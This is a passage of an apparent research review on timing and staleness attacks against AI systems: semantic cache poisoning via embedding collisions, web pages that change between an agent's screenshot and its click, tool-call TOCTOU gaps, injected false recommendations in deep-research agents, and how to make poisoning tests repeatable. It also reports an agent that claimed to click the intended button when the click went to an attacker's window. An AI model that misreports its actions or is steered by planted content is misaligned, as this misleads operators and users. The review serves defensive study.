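The timings come from one product in 2024, with at most a few hundred related files, and Microsoft can change its indexing at any time. Unlike Lasso's count, this measurement is easy to repeat. A company can save a harmless invented fact in its own account, delete it, and keep asking about it until the answer changes.

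### How the polling interval sets the lag

*Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (Faruk and Abdullah, 2026) shows where such delays come from in a much smaller system, an assistant added to an existing database of about 20 articles. A separate program polled the database, checking for new entries every two seconds, and added them to the index. Entries appeared in the index an average of 911 milliseconds after they were written, and never more than 2,026 milliseconds after.

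The polling interval accounts for almost all of that. An entry can arrive at any point in the two-second cycle, so it waits one second on average and two at most, and indexing adds a few hundredths of a second:

average lag = half the polling interval + indexing time

longest lag = the whole polling interval + indexing time

The measured average is slightly below one second because the test used only 40 entries, and its 95% confidence interval is 730 to 1,093 milliseconds. With hourly polling, the same system would lag by half an hour on average. The test ran on one computer, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the lag at a large company.

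One of the 40 entries was indexed but never counted as retrievable, because it ranked 12th of 43 for its query and the test counted only the top ten.

Faruk and Abdullah timed new entries but not deletions, which can be harder to detect. Their program requests records with a newer modification date than the last ones it retrieved. A deleted record has no modification date and does not appear in the results, so a program that polls this way can keep its copy of the record indefinitely. The database can prevent this by leaving a small deletion notice in the record's place until every index has read it.

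### Checking the version at the moment of use

An assistant can avoid depending on the polling interval by checking each file when a search retrieves a passage from it. The index stores a version identifier, such as a revision number, with every passage. Before sending a passage to the model, the system checks the document store for the file's current version and whether the user may still read it. If the versions match and the user has permission, the model gets the passage. If the versions differ, the system either fetches the new text or leaves the passage out. If the file no longer exists, the system drops the passage.

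*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states the principle for agents that search code: "Admit only evidence tied to the current state." Checking the current state would have caught the deleted files on the company drive. It would also have caught Lasso's repositories, because GitHub was already returning an error for them.

Checking versions adds a request for every passage. Assistants search a ready-made index because it is fast, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that keeping the whole index up to date in real time would slow answers and use more computing power. Version checks add less delay and computation because they cover only the few files that a question brings up. An assistant that refuses to use unchecked passages can't answer at all while the document store is offline. That may be acceptable for drug doses, where an outdated answer is dangerous, but needlessly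 strict for last year's sales figures.

Version checks work best inside one organisation, where the document store assigns the version numbers. On the open web, the site's own server reports whether a page has changed, and a dishonest site can give new text an old version number. A matching version shows only that the text is current, so a false report still on the drive would pass the check.

### When a new question gets an old answer

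Running a language model takes time and money, so some services store its answers and reuse them. A semantic cache does this by turning each question into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It scores how similar a new question's embedding is to those of earlier questions, with 1 as the maximum. If the best score reaches a set threshold, the service returns the stored answer to the matching question without running the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer such caches to businesses that build on their cloud services.

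Web cache poisoning is the older parallel. Many websites put a cache between their server and their visitors so the server doesn't have to build the same page repeatedly. The cache stores each response under a key, usually the page's address. If an attacker can get the server to produce a harmful response and the cache stores it, later visitors to that address receive it until it expires or someone clears it. An agent that fetches the page "live" may therefore get a poisoned copy even though the site's own files are clean. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that semantic caches have a similar weakness. These caches are also more permissive, because a new question doesn't have to match the old one exactly.

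### The threshold between reuse and wrong matches

A low threshold saves more money but produces more wrong matches. Raising it helps only up to a point, because similar questions can need different answers. "What is the dose for an adult?" and "What is the dose for a child?" are almost the same sentence. Two people can also ask for the adult dose in very different words. If the adult and child questions score as more similar than two versions of the adult question, any threshold that matches the two versions will also match the adult question with the child one.

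This happens often even without an attacker. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed 63,796 real prompts from the chatbot comparison site LMArena with a threshold of 0.90. Of the matches, 84.2% were invalid, meaning the benchmark did not class the two prompts as equivalent. Open-ended chat is a hard case, but 46.7% of matches were still invalid on a set of classification tasks.

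Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a lower limit on the problem:

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the answer suits / share of questions it matches)

Suppose a stored answer suits 2% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 5%. Even if that 5% includes every question the answer suits, the other 3% get a wrong answer, so at least 60% of the matches are wrong.

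A semantic cache saves money only if small changes in a question's wording barely change its embedding, which is the opposite of what a cryptographic hash needs. An attacker can exploit this by creating a collision, a question that scores as a match for another despite having a different meaning. The cache stores the harmful answer to the attacker's question and returns it when someone else asks the innocent one.

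### What the attack tests found

The two teams that attacked commercial caches got similar results. Wu and colleagues succeeded in 82% of attempts on Amazon's service, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. The best method in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* produced a match for 81% of innocent questions on Amazon's service and 88% on Microsoft's. The success rate for Wu's team hardly changed until the similarity threshold passed 0.95, then fell sharply. The default thresholds were much lower, at 0.75 for Amazon and typically 0.8 elsewhere.

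These rates may not apply to a busy public service. Wu's team ran its cloud tests on its own installations, with randomly chosen questions in the cache. When the cache already held questions very similar to the target, the attack failed more often, because an existing answer could match better than the planted one. Competing answers therefore give popular questions some protection, as they did in the tests of AI search.

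A model that processes an ordinary planted page may reject it or use another source instead. A semantic cache can send the harmful answer to the user without any model processing it at that point, so a model more likely to reject suspect content would not protect that user. Agents can also cache the results of actions. In one test in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, cache collisions reduced an agent's rate of correct answers from 87% to 3%. In a staged example, a trading agent placed an order to sell shares after its user had asked only about market news.

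How long a planted answer lasts depends on the cache's settings. Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba's default expiry time is ten seconds. GPTCache, the most widely used open-source cache of this kind, holds 1,000 entries by default and removes old ones to make room. If it removes the oldest first and gains two entries a second, a planted answer lasts a little over eight minutes. In a small office that adds 100 entries a day, it would last ten days. GPTCache can also remove the entry that has gone unused the longest, in which case a planted answer stays in the cache longer each time a victim receives it.

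A short expiry time limits how long a planted answer lasts, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from planting another. It also limits ordinary staleness, which adds up across stores. If an assistant's index can be a day behind its documents and its semantic cache keeps answers for an hour, a user can receive information that is 25 hours out of date.

### Defences for reused answers

The most direct defence is to give each user a separate cache, so that one person's planted answer can't reach anyone else. This also removes most of the savings from caching, because individual users seldom ask the same thing twice.

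Other defences keep the shared cache but check each match before using it. Wu's team measured how unexpected the stored answer was as a reply to the new question, and in its tests this caught 81% to 100% of poisoned matches, depending on the attack. The team warns that the check works less well for matters of opinion, where a planted recommendation for an obscure headset sounds as natural as any other.

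*LaCache* (2026) has the model begin a fresh answer and compares its first few words with those of the stored answer. In its own tests, this reduced successful attacks to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's normal usefulness. *Similarity Is Not Validity* tested it with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches, and found that it blocked every poisoned entry from a cruder attack but only 37% to 39% of those from two attacks written in fluent language. A wrong answer can begin with the same words as the right one and differ only in a name, so comparing the first few words can miss it.

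As a defence, the same study proposes removing parts of the stored question and checking whether the rest matches the new question better. If it does, and the removed part seems to have shaped the stored answer, the cache rejects the match. This blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries and added about 0.02 milliseconds per match. It also cut the success rate of an attack tailored to the defence from 58.7% to 8.7%. The same team designed both the defence and the attack it handled least well, so tests by others would be useful.

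By the time Wu's team published in February 2026, Alibaba had confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation. Amazon and Microsoft were still investigating.

Legitimate answers that have gone out of date need a different fix. A cache can record which version of each document an answer used and discard the answer when any of those documents changes. This would not remove a planted answer that relied on no document, because no document change would trigger its removal.

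## Pages and records that change while an agent is thinking

Even an agent that uses no index, cache or stored answer works from a copy of the page. It takes a screenshot or reads the text, and the page keeps running while the model spends several seconds deciding what to do. The agent then acts on the live page. Although the copy is only seconds old, the agent may spend money based on it.

Jiang and colleagues define a TOCTOU flaw in a browser agent by two conditions:

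page at the check ≠ page at the use

target of the action at the check ≠ target of the action at the use

The target is the element or value that the action refers to. The second condition matters more because a page can change without affecting the target. For example, a clock on the page may update while an agent prepares to click a link, but the link stays the same.

In one of the team's test cases, a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the click. The button hasn't moved, so the click still lands on it and buys a $700 ticket. The agent checked the budget correctly, but the result was out of date when it clicked a few seconds later.

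### How long the gap lasts

Most of the gap between observing and acting is the model's thinking time. Xu (2026) measured the gap in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, using a Linux desktop that Claude Opus 4.6 operated from screenshots. Over ten tasks, the time from screenshot to click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks is a small sample, but other agents have gaps of the same order. Jiang's team estimated 10 to 15 seconds for its browser agent. Lilienthal and Hong found an average of 1.70 seconds between two calls to simulated Slack tools, which involve no screenshots.

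The formula for crawled pages also applies here when changes come at random. If the part of the page that matters changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes within 6.51 seconds is 1 − e^(−6.51/60), or about 10%. Shortening the gap to 0.13 seconds would lower the chance to 0.2%. A hostile page doesn't change at random, so the chance that it changes during the gap can be much higher.

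### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang's team built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases on live sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. The team ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| What changes | Examples | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a rotating advert moves on | 7 of 10 |
| Values | A ticket price rises; an item sells out | 10 of 10 |
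| Time limits | A one-time password expires | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes choose a button or link by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they click whatever has moved there. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page's code but still failed because it clicks by position. Choosing an element by its identity resembles the old fix for file races, in which a program keeps a reference to the file itself. This method doesn't help when a price changes, because the agent still clicks the intended button but the price is no longer the one it read.

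Each agent failed either all the cases of a given kind or none of them. This is probably largely because the team designed the test pages to change while an agent was still planning. The results therefore show that the agents don't notice such changes, but not how often changes on an ordinary site would make them fail.

The failures also differ in seriousness. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, an agent failed if it reported a price that had since moved. Those prices update every few seconds, so nobody who takes ten seconds to answer could pass reliably. An expired password usually just requires another attempt, although an agent that is always too slow may never log in. The purchases and bids above the user's limit are the most worrying, because the user may not be able to undo them.

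### Checking the page just before acting

An agent can reduce the risk by checking for changes just before it acts. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. Just before the action, the agent's software reads that record and, if anything has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user.

The team added this check to one of the ten agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent had previously failed in all 14, but with the check it never carried out a mistaken action. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. For comparison, the team tried adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions, which made no measurable difference.

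The check and the click are still separate operations, about 0.13 seconds apart, because browsers give outside programs no general way to freeze a page. When the team tried to change the page within that gap, it succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one approach and 3 of 1,000 with another. That is a small risk for one user, but an attack on a page that thousands of agents visit could succeed a few times. The low rate also depends on the agent's planning time, which varied by several seconds, so an agent with steadier timing would be less protected.

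An agent can get a perfect score in this test without finishing the task, because the score only counts mistaken actions. When a password expired, the check stopped the agent from submitting it but could not log the user in. The check also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advert elsewhere on the page. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this will cause unnecessary pauses but didn't measure how many. On a page that refreshes every few seconds, an agent that thinks for ten seconds might never get to act.

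Xu's defence uses screenshots, so it also covers programs outside the browser. Just before the click, it takes a second screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click if either the area around the click or the rest of the screen has changed too much, or if a new window has a suspicious title, such as one containing "warning".

In the main tests with Claude, this defence stopped the click in all 180 trials in which something visibly changed. Not all of those clicks would have landed on the attacker's window, since only 75 did in 180 trials without the defence. In the other trials without it, the window was out of the way or prevented the agent from continuing. The defence raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

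The defence failed when a change altered what a web page did but not how it looked, because the two screenshots it compared were practically identical. In 44 of 45 such trials, the click still submitted the form to the wrong place. Xu proposes also checking the page's code but leaves this to future work.

Xu also assumes that the attacker can already run programs in the user's desktop session. Someone with that much access could often harm the user without involving the agent. The trials are therefore better evidence that agents miss changes than that such attacks are likely.

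### The cost of false alarms

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) later tested Xu's defence on ordinary tasks with no attacker. They used 100 desktop tasks, where the screen is mostly still, and 49 web tasks with pages that keep changing. On the desktop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.3% of the time with the defence and 66.3% without it, which is no clear difference. On the web tasks, it succeeded 33.3% of the time with the defence and 39.5% without it.

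Much of the loss came on live dashboards, where success fell from 70% to 52%. Su and colleagues argue that comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. That is plausible, but the overall six-point drop is weak evidence. In a separate set of runs, an unprotected agent with the same fixed two-second pause also scored 33.3%. Su's team was also comparing Xu's defence with a method of its own.

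Checking a click added 1.4 seconds on the desktop tasks, while Xu measured less than 0.1 seconds on a different setup.

The web tasks come from *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026), which provides 100 self-contained pages with their scoring programs. Other teams can repeat the comparison because the pages and programs are public and don't depend on live sites.

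Su and colleagues' own method uses a small second model to monitor the screen for changes that matter. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel an action, or end a wait early. With all three functions on, the agent succeeded in 44.2% of web runs. The area around the target had changed before 3.6% of its targeted actions, compared with 15.9% when the second model could not cancel actions. But 21 of the 49 tasks failed in every run, with or without the second model. On those tasks the main model needed about nine seconds per step, and the page often changed faster than that, so checking for changes could not keep its decisions up to date.

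### The gap between two tool calls

Many agents work by calling tools and never look at a screen. An agent might call one tool to read a calendar and another to book a meeting. If someone else takes the free slot after the first call but before the second, the agent double-books it.

Lilienthal and Hong looked for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. They excluded tasks designed to test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66 of the 97 tasks. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of the tool calls that complete it. They read these solutions by hand and judged that 56 of the 66 contained a possible TOCTOU flaw, because a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

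They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans. It reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were too specific to leave much choice of tools.

Another defence was an automatic monitor that would stop the agent before it completed a risky check and use. GPT-4o used the tool descriptions to list the pairs of tools that could form one. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent made. Tool descriptions alone are not enough, because the user's request also determines whether a booking depends on an earlier look at the calendar.

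Joining two tools into one worked much better. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap between the check and the use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the software no longer returned to the model between the two calls. This is close to the classic fix of combining check and use in one operation, but another program could still change the record during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Joined tools also suit only conditions that software can test, such as whether a slot is free. If the model has to read an email before deciding whether to reply, it has to run between the two calls.

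With all three defences in use, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% starting figure and the 85% from the hand count (56 of 66) measure different things. The hand count covered reference solutions, which the researchers examined for anything that could go out of date. The 12% describes runs that GPT-4o carried out, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which of those were vulnerable.

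The 12% appears to come from the automatic monitor. If the monitor caught 14% of the 56 vulnerable tasks, it flagged eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, the 12% leaves out most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement to 8% is a fall from eight runs to five. Both the 85% and the 12% count cases in which a change at the wrong moment could have caused a mistake, not successful attacks.

### When the change is several steps back

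A check just before a click covers only the current page. In longer tasks, the agent may have read the crucial fact on another page several steps earlier, and the current page won't show that the fact has since changed.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (*EnvOS*, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace without an attacker. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment using information from mail, a calendar and a booking site. After the site showed the agent a session's location, the software moved the session without announcing it. The team ran the same 16 bookings under three conditions.

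| What the agent saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the session's record | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the plain reminder. Following it would have used some of the 48 actions allowed for the task, so showing the location may have helped partly by saving those actions. A booking site can provide the same help by repeating the current details on its confirmation page.

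The other task was to approve insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. The correct payment was the claim minus the deductible, capped at the current limit. Suppose a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible. The insurer should pay $800 if the limit is $1,000, but only $600 if the limit has dropped to $600. An agent that uses the old limit would overpay by $200.

Opus 5 approved all ten claims correctly without help, because it looked up the policy again each time. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine of ten when the site showed the current policy before approval. That improvement was statistically significant in the team's planned test, but not after a later correction for all 12 tests in the paper.

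Opus 5's opposite results in the two tasks may come partly from differences in the instructions. The claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change, while the clinic instructions gave no such hint. Each result also comes from one run per case in an artificial setting.

General advice to be careful helped little here, as in the tests by Jiang's team and by Lilienthal and Hong. Agents did much better when the software showed them the current value or blocked the outdated action.

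### Blocking only the changes that matter

For actions on a database, the software can make the write conditional, so that the database checks a condition and changes the record in a single step, without relying on the model to check. Database programmers used this remedy long before AI agents existed, but choosing the condition is difficult.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several conditions on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In their main example, an agent wants to release a data file that has passed its quality tests. If the file then fails a test, the release becomes unsafe. If someone only adds an audit note, the record gets a new version number but the release is still safe. The team ran scripted trials in a PostgreSQL database, making each change just before the write took effect.

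| Condition for the write | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe writes in all trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| This record's version has not changed | 80% | 0% |
| The action's safety requirements still hold | 0% | 0% |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of cases, because four-fifths of the harmless changes altered the record's version number, and a version check blocks the action in every such case. Blocking matters more here than when an assistant looks up a document, because a blocked action has to wait until the agent plans it again, while an assistant that finds a new version of a document can read it.

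Checking the safety requirements has the best results in the table, but it protects only against dangers someone has written down. The team also tested five dangers outside the stated requirements, and the check missed all five. An operator who isn't sure the list is complete may prefer the version check, despite the extra interruptions.

Zheng and colleagues found another weakness in version checks. If the model has to state which version it saw, it may write the wrong number, and that number may happen to match the changed record's current version. With three small open models, this let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the software recorded the version itself.

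A conditional write for the $500 ticket would be a single request to buy it only if the price is still $600 or less. The seller's system would have to support such requests and apply the limit honestly, and a dishonest seller has no reason to do either. The user's bank could enforce a spending limit without relying on the seller.

### Accidents and attacks outside the laboratory

Accidental changes of this kind are easy to find on real sites. Jiang and colleagues recorded an advert on the Forbes home page that loaded late and covered part of the area an agent might be about to click. The promotions on eBay's and Amazon's home pages rotate automatically. A person usually notices such a change and waits, but an agent working from an old screenshot clicks anyway.

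Nobody knows how often this spoils real tasks. The closest figures come from Su and colleagues' desktop tests, where something on the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of targeted actions. If that 1.2% rate applied independently to each action, a task with 50 targeted actions would have about a 45% chance of at least one such change (1 − 0.988⁵⁰), though many of those changes would be harmless. These figures also come from test tasks, and Kadu and colleagues warn that their own experiments don't show how often records change during real work.

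None of these studies documents a hostile page or program exploiting the gap against a real user. That may be because attackers have easier methods, such as a dishonest shop that misleads an agent from the start. But attacks that exploit the gap would also be hard to notice. In Xu's trials, the agent consistently reported clicking the intended button when the click had gone to the attacker's window. An operator who kept only the agent's account would see nothing wrong, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there have been none. A screenshot taken at each click would make these attacks easier to find.

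Evidence from real software is firmer for a related flaw in the tools that agents use to fetch web pages. Such a tool often runs inside a private network, so it should refuse addresses that lead to internal systems. It checks a site by looking up the numeric address behind the site's name. If it looks up the name again when it connects, it may get a different address and open it without checking it.

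VulDB's *Submit #795224* describes this flaw in the fetch tool of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and links to a fix. Miggo's *CVE 2026 30858* describes a similar case, in which a tool checked an address once and a separate browser component then did its own lookup of the name. GitLab's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (March 3, 2026) covers another OpenClaw flaw, which did not depend on timing. With certain proxy settings, the tool checked one destination but could send the connection by a different route.

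The usual fix for the repeated lookup is to look up the name once, check the numeric address returned, and connect to that same address. Advisories like these show that software people could install had these flaws, but not that anyone exploited them.

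## Live web or frozen copy: making attack tests repeatable

Jiang's team built test pages that change on a fixed schedule, so anyone can repeat the test. A test of AI search on the live web can't be repeated this way, because the pages, the index and often the model will have changed by the next attempt. The alternative is a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of documents that an agent searches instead of the web. Anyone who has the collection can repeat the test, but the harmful page is usually in it from the start, so the test skips crawling and indexing.

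### Three chances multiplied

The zero for low-visibility pages in the Abu Dhabi study was ambiguous because a page can fail at three different points. Adding the test date to that breakdown makes it useful for comparing tests:

overall success = chance of being indexed by test day × chance of retrieval once indexed × chance of influence once retrieved

"Influence" is whatever the test counts as success, such as an answer that repeats a false claim.

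In an invented example, half of a team's test pages are in the index a few days after publication. The agent retrieves 40% of the indexed pages, and 60% of those it retrieves change its answer, so the success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%. Two weeks later, all the pages are in the index and the rate is 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the attack appears twice as effective even though the model is the same.

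Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the team tests a second model only on the later date, and only 45% of the retrieved pages influence it. It scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 18%, which looks worse than the first model's 12% even though it resists better.

With a frozen corpus that already contains the pages, the attack would succeed against the first model 24% of the time on either date. If the researchers hand the page directly to the model, the success rate is 60%. All three figures are correct for the same attack on the same model, so readers learn little from a success rate unless they know which of the three chances the test included.

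The example assumes that late-indexed pages rank as well as early ones. They may not, because crawlers tend to reach well-linked sites first, and those sites may also rank higher. If the agent retrieves only 20% of the late-indexed half, the later rate is 18% rather than 24%.

### How far live results drift

For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues sent the same queries to Google two months apart. The two sets of ordinary results shared 45% of their pages, while the AI summaries shared 18%. The team also asked AI search systems questions that could be answered with yes, no or neither. Up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes and up to 28% within 24 hours. The web changes much more in a day than in five minutes, so most of this variation probably came from the systems themselves.

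Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, can vary even more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared links by the number of different links across both. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 links, so two reports would have shared only one or two. Pykälä and Kaski could not tell whether the agent had retrieved different pages each time or had cited different ones from a similar set.

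That result comes from one prompt and one product. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compared three products on a life-science prompt, and even the most consistent one changed about 70% of its references between runs.

A system's error rate can stay nearly the same even when its searches return different pages. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested a system that searches the web to help it grade other models' answers, and repeated the searches for 2,000 questions about three months later. The average overlap between the old and new top three results, ignoring order, was 0.47 on one question set and 0.40 on the other, where two shared pages out of three would give 0.5. The error rate among the grades that the system accepted changed by no more than about two percentage points. Many pages can support the same correct answer, but a planted claim may depend on a single page,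 so an attack test is likely to be more sensitive to changes in search results.

Changes to live pages can also affect the scoring. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' claims against the current version of the pages they cite. When it rescored the same saved outputs, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Apart from any noise in the automated scoring, the drop came from changes to the pages.

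A live test can still support a firm conclusion if the effect is much larger than the drift. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026) compared two versions of a program that searches for fake shopping sites. It ran one version three times and the other twice, changing only the start time between runs of the same version. The better version found 6.7 to 8.3 times as many sites as the other, depending on which runs are compared. By contrast, ordinary variation could easily explain the small gain that the Abu Dhabi team saw when it asked models to look for newer discussions.

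### What a frozen corpus fixes and leaves out

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes this drift by using a frozen corpus of 100,195 web documents for 830 difficult research questions. With GPT-5, changing only the search method raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. On the live web, some of that gain might have come from changes in the pages or the index. The benchmark contains no attacks, but in an attack test, the same kind of swap could show whether a harmful page succeeded because the search ranked it highly or because the model relied on its content.

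A frozen copy also leaves out part of the web. The original benchmark had 1,266 questions and no documents, so the team had an AI model search for pages that supported each answer. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because it could not download at least one of the cited pages, some of which did not exist. Human checkers then removed 175 more, so about a third of the questions were lost. Pages may be hard to copy because they block crawlers, depend on scripts or have disappeared. A frozen corpus therefore probably underrepresents unstable pages, where timing matters most.

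A frozen copy also gets older. *CORE* (November 2026), a study of search methods, still used the same 100,195 documents, along with a copy of Wikipedia from November 1, 2023. Old documents are fine for comparing search methods on questions with settled answers, but not for testing how an agent handles breaking news.

The size of the collection matters too. *CORE* also ran a version of the benchmark on 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as in the small collection. A planted page would face far more competition there, so a success rate from the small collection might not hold. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that differences in corpus size, ranking method and mix of pages make results from simulated collections hard to compare. They call for shared frozen snapshots of the web, with a ranking component that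 researchers can swap and a standard way to add test pages.

Even in a frozen corpus, an attack page may never reach the model. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection avoided this problem by placing the harmful text where the model was certain to read it. One test put the text in the user's latest email, then had the user ask about that email. When Chang's team added ordinary injected text to 11 standard document collections, natural questions never retrieved it.

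The team also showed that a determined attacker can get past this barrier, so the zero applies to ordinary text and does not prove that a system is safe. Its tests still begin with the harmful item already in the collection, so they measure the second and third chances and treat the first as certain.

### Tests that control exposure

Other studies fix or record whether an agent receives a bad page, so that they can measure the page's influence separately. *SafeSearch* (2025) adds one unreliable website to the genuine results of an agent's first search. Every agent receives this page, so differences in outcome can't come from one agent failing to find it. Later searches return only genuine results, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. The genuine results can still differ between runs unless the researchers save them.

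In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) placed software between three open-source agents and a live Google search service. They let the agents' own searches determine whether a chosen page was retrieved. If it was, the software added a false recommendation to the text before the agent saw it. The real page stayed unchanged, so no other reader saw the recommendation. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

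| Agent | Altered page returned | Invented name in the report, if returned | Invented name in the report, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, because the invented name never appeared in a report unless the agent had received the altered text. Co-STORM was slightly more likely than STORM to repeat the false recommendation after receiving the page, but STORM repeated it more often overall because it received the page more often.

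The difference was larger when the agents got full pages instead of short search extracts and the team altered three pages per topic. In runs with exposure, Co-STORM repeated the invented name 52.5% of the time and STORM 40.6%. Across all runs, STORM had the higher rate, at 30.7% compared with 18.8% for Co-STORM, so which agent appears safer depends on the measure.

The overall rate depends heavily on the topic. When the team asked Co-STORM a second set of 460 varied questions, this time about medical supplements, the overall rate fell from 30.7% to 10%. This was mostly because Co-STORM encountered the altered text much less often, with exposure falling to 21.5%. The rate after exposure fell only slightly, from 50.6% to 46.5%.

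The test leaves out the first of the three chances, because the software added the false text instantly. A real edit would have to survive the site's moderators until a crawler returned, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither moderation nor indexing lag. To use an invented figure, if moderators removed half of such edits before the crawler came, STORM's 37% would drop to about 19%. The agents also ran on an old model, GPT-4o-mini.

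*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter meant to reduce a model's exposure to harmful pages. The filter scores each page that a search returns, withholds the suspicious ones and replaces them with results from further down the list. The test used a frozen collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, with 300 questions and four types of harmful page per question. With a standard word-matching search, the harmful page was among the ten passed to the model in 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it. The filter wrongly withheld about 0.6% of harmless results.

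Zhou and colleagues claim only that the filter reduced exposure, not that it stopped 83% of successful attacks. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the harmful page always reached the top five before filtering, but two small open models produced no confirmed hijacks even without the filter, so there were none for it to reduce. Their collection also doesn't record how fresh each page is, so the test can't show how the filter would handle a page that arrives late or changes after a check.

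None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested poisoning on a commercial product all the way from publishing false material to getting the product's answer. Outsiders can't intercept what such a product retrieves, so they would have to put the false material on the public web, which Zhang and colleagues considered unethical. The Fudan and Abu Dhabi teams came closest to a full test of commercial AI search, using invented claims that were meant to be harmless.

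### Do saved copies hide the lag?

A frozen corpus removes the lag that researchers studying delays want to measure, because the harmful page is either present or absent for the entire test.

A dated series of copies preserves the indexing lag that a single copy loses. If a test page is missing from Monday's copy and present in Thursday's, it entered the index between those days, and anyone can run the same question on both copies. The interval between copies limits how precisely the lag can be measured. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), a shared evaluation of search systems, already tests retrieval on a web collection that changes over time. Its organisers had found in earlier work that system rankings change over time and that the most effective system is not necessarily the most consistent.

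Researchers who can't copy a commercial index can save what it returned. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) relies on a search service whose operator can change the index and ranking without notice. It advises testing all agents within one short period and publishing the raw search responses so that others can replay them. The saved responses cover only the queries that the original agents sent, so there is none for a newer model that words its query differently.

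Researchers can also repeat live tests over a long period. The Fudan team tested daily for 15 days, and the 2011 study of cloaked search results ran for five months. *TimeWarp* (2026) calls this approach essentially impractical because important changes to websites take a long time and sites increasingly block automated visitors. That objection is reasonable for studies of how agents cope with website redesigns, but indexing is often much faster than a redesign.

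Researchers can also combine the two methods, using a live test with harmless markers to measure how many pages are in the index each day and a frozen test to measure retrieval and influence. In the invented example, the frozen test gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. If the live test finds 20% of the pages indexed after one day, 50% after four and all of them after 18, the estimated success rates are 4.8%, 12% and 24%. For these estimates to be accurate, the two tests need to use similar pages, and the frozen collection needs to be about as competitive as the live web.

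### Why archived crawls favour long-lived attacks

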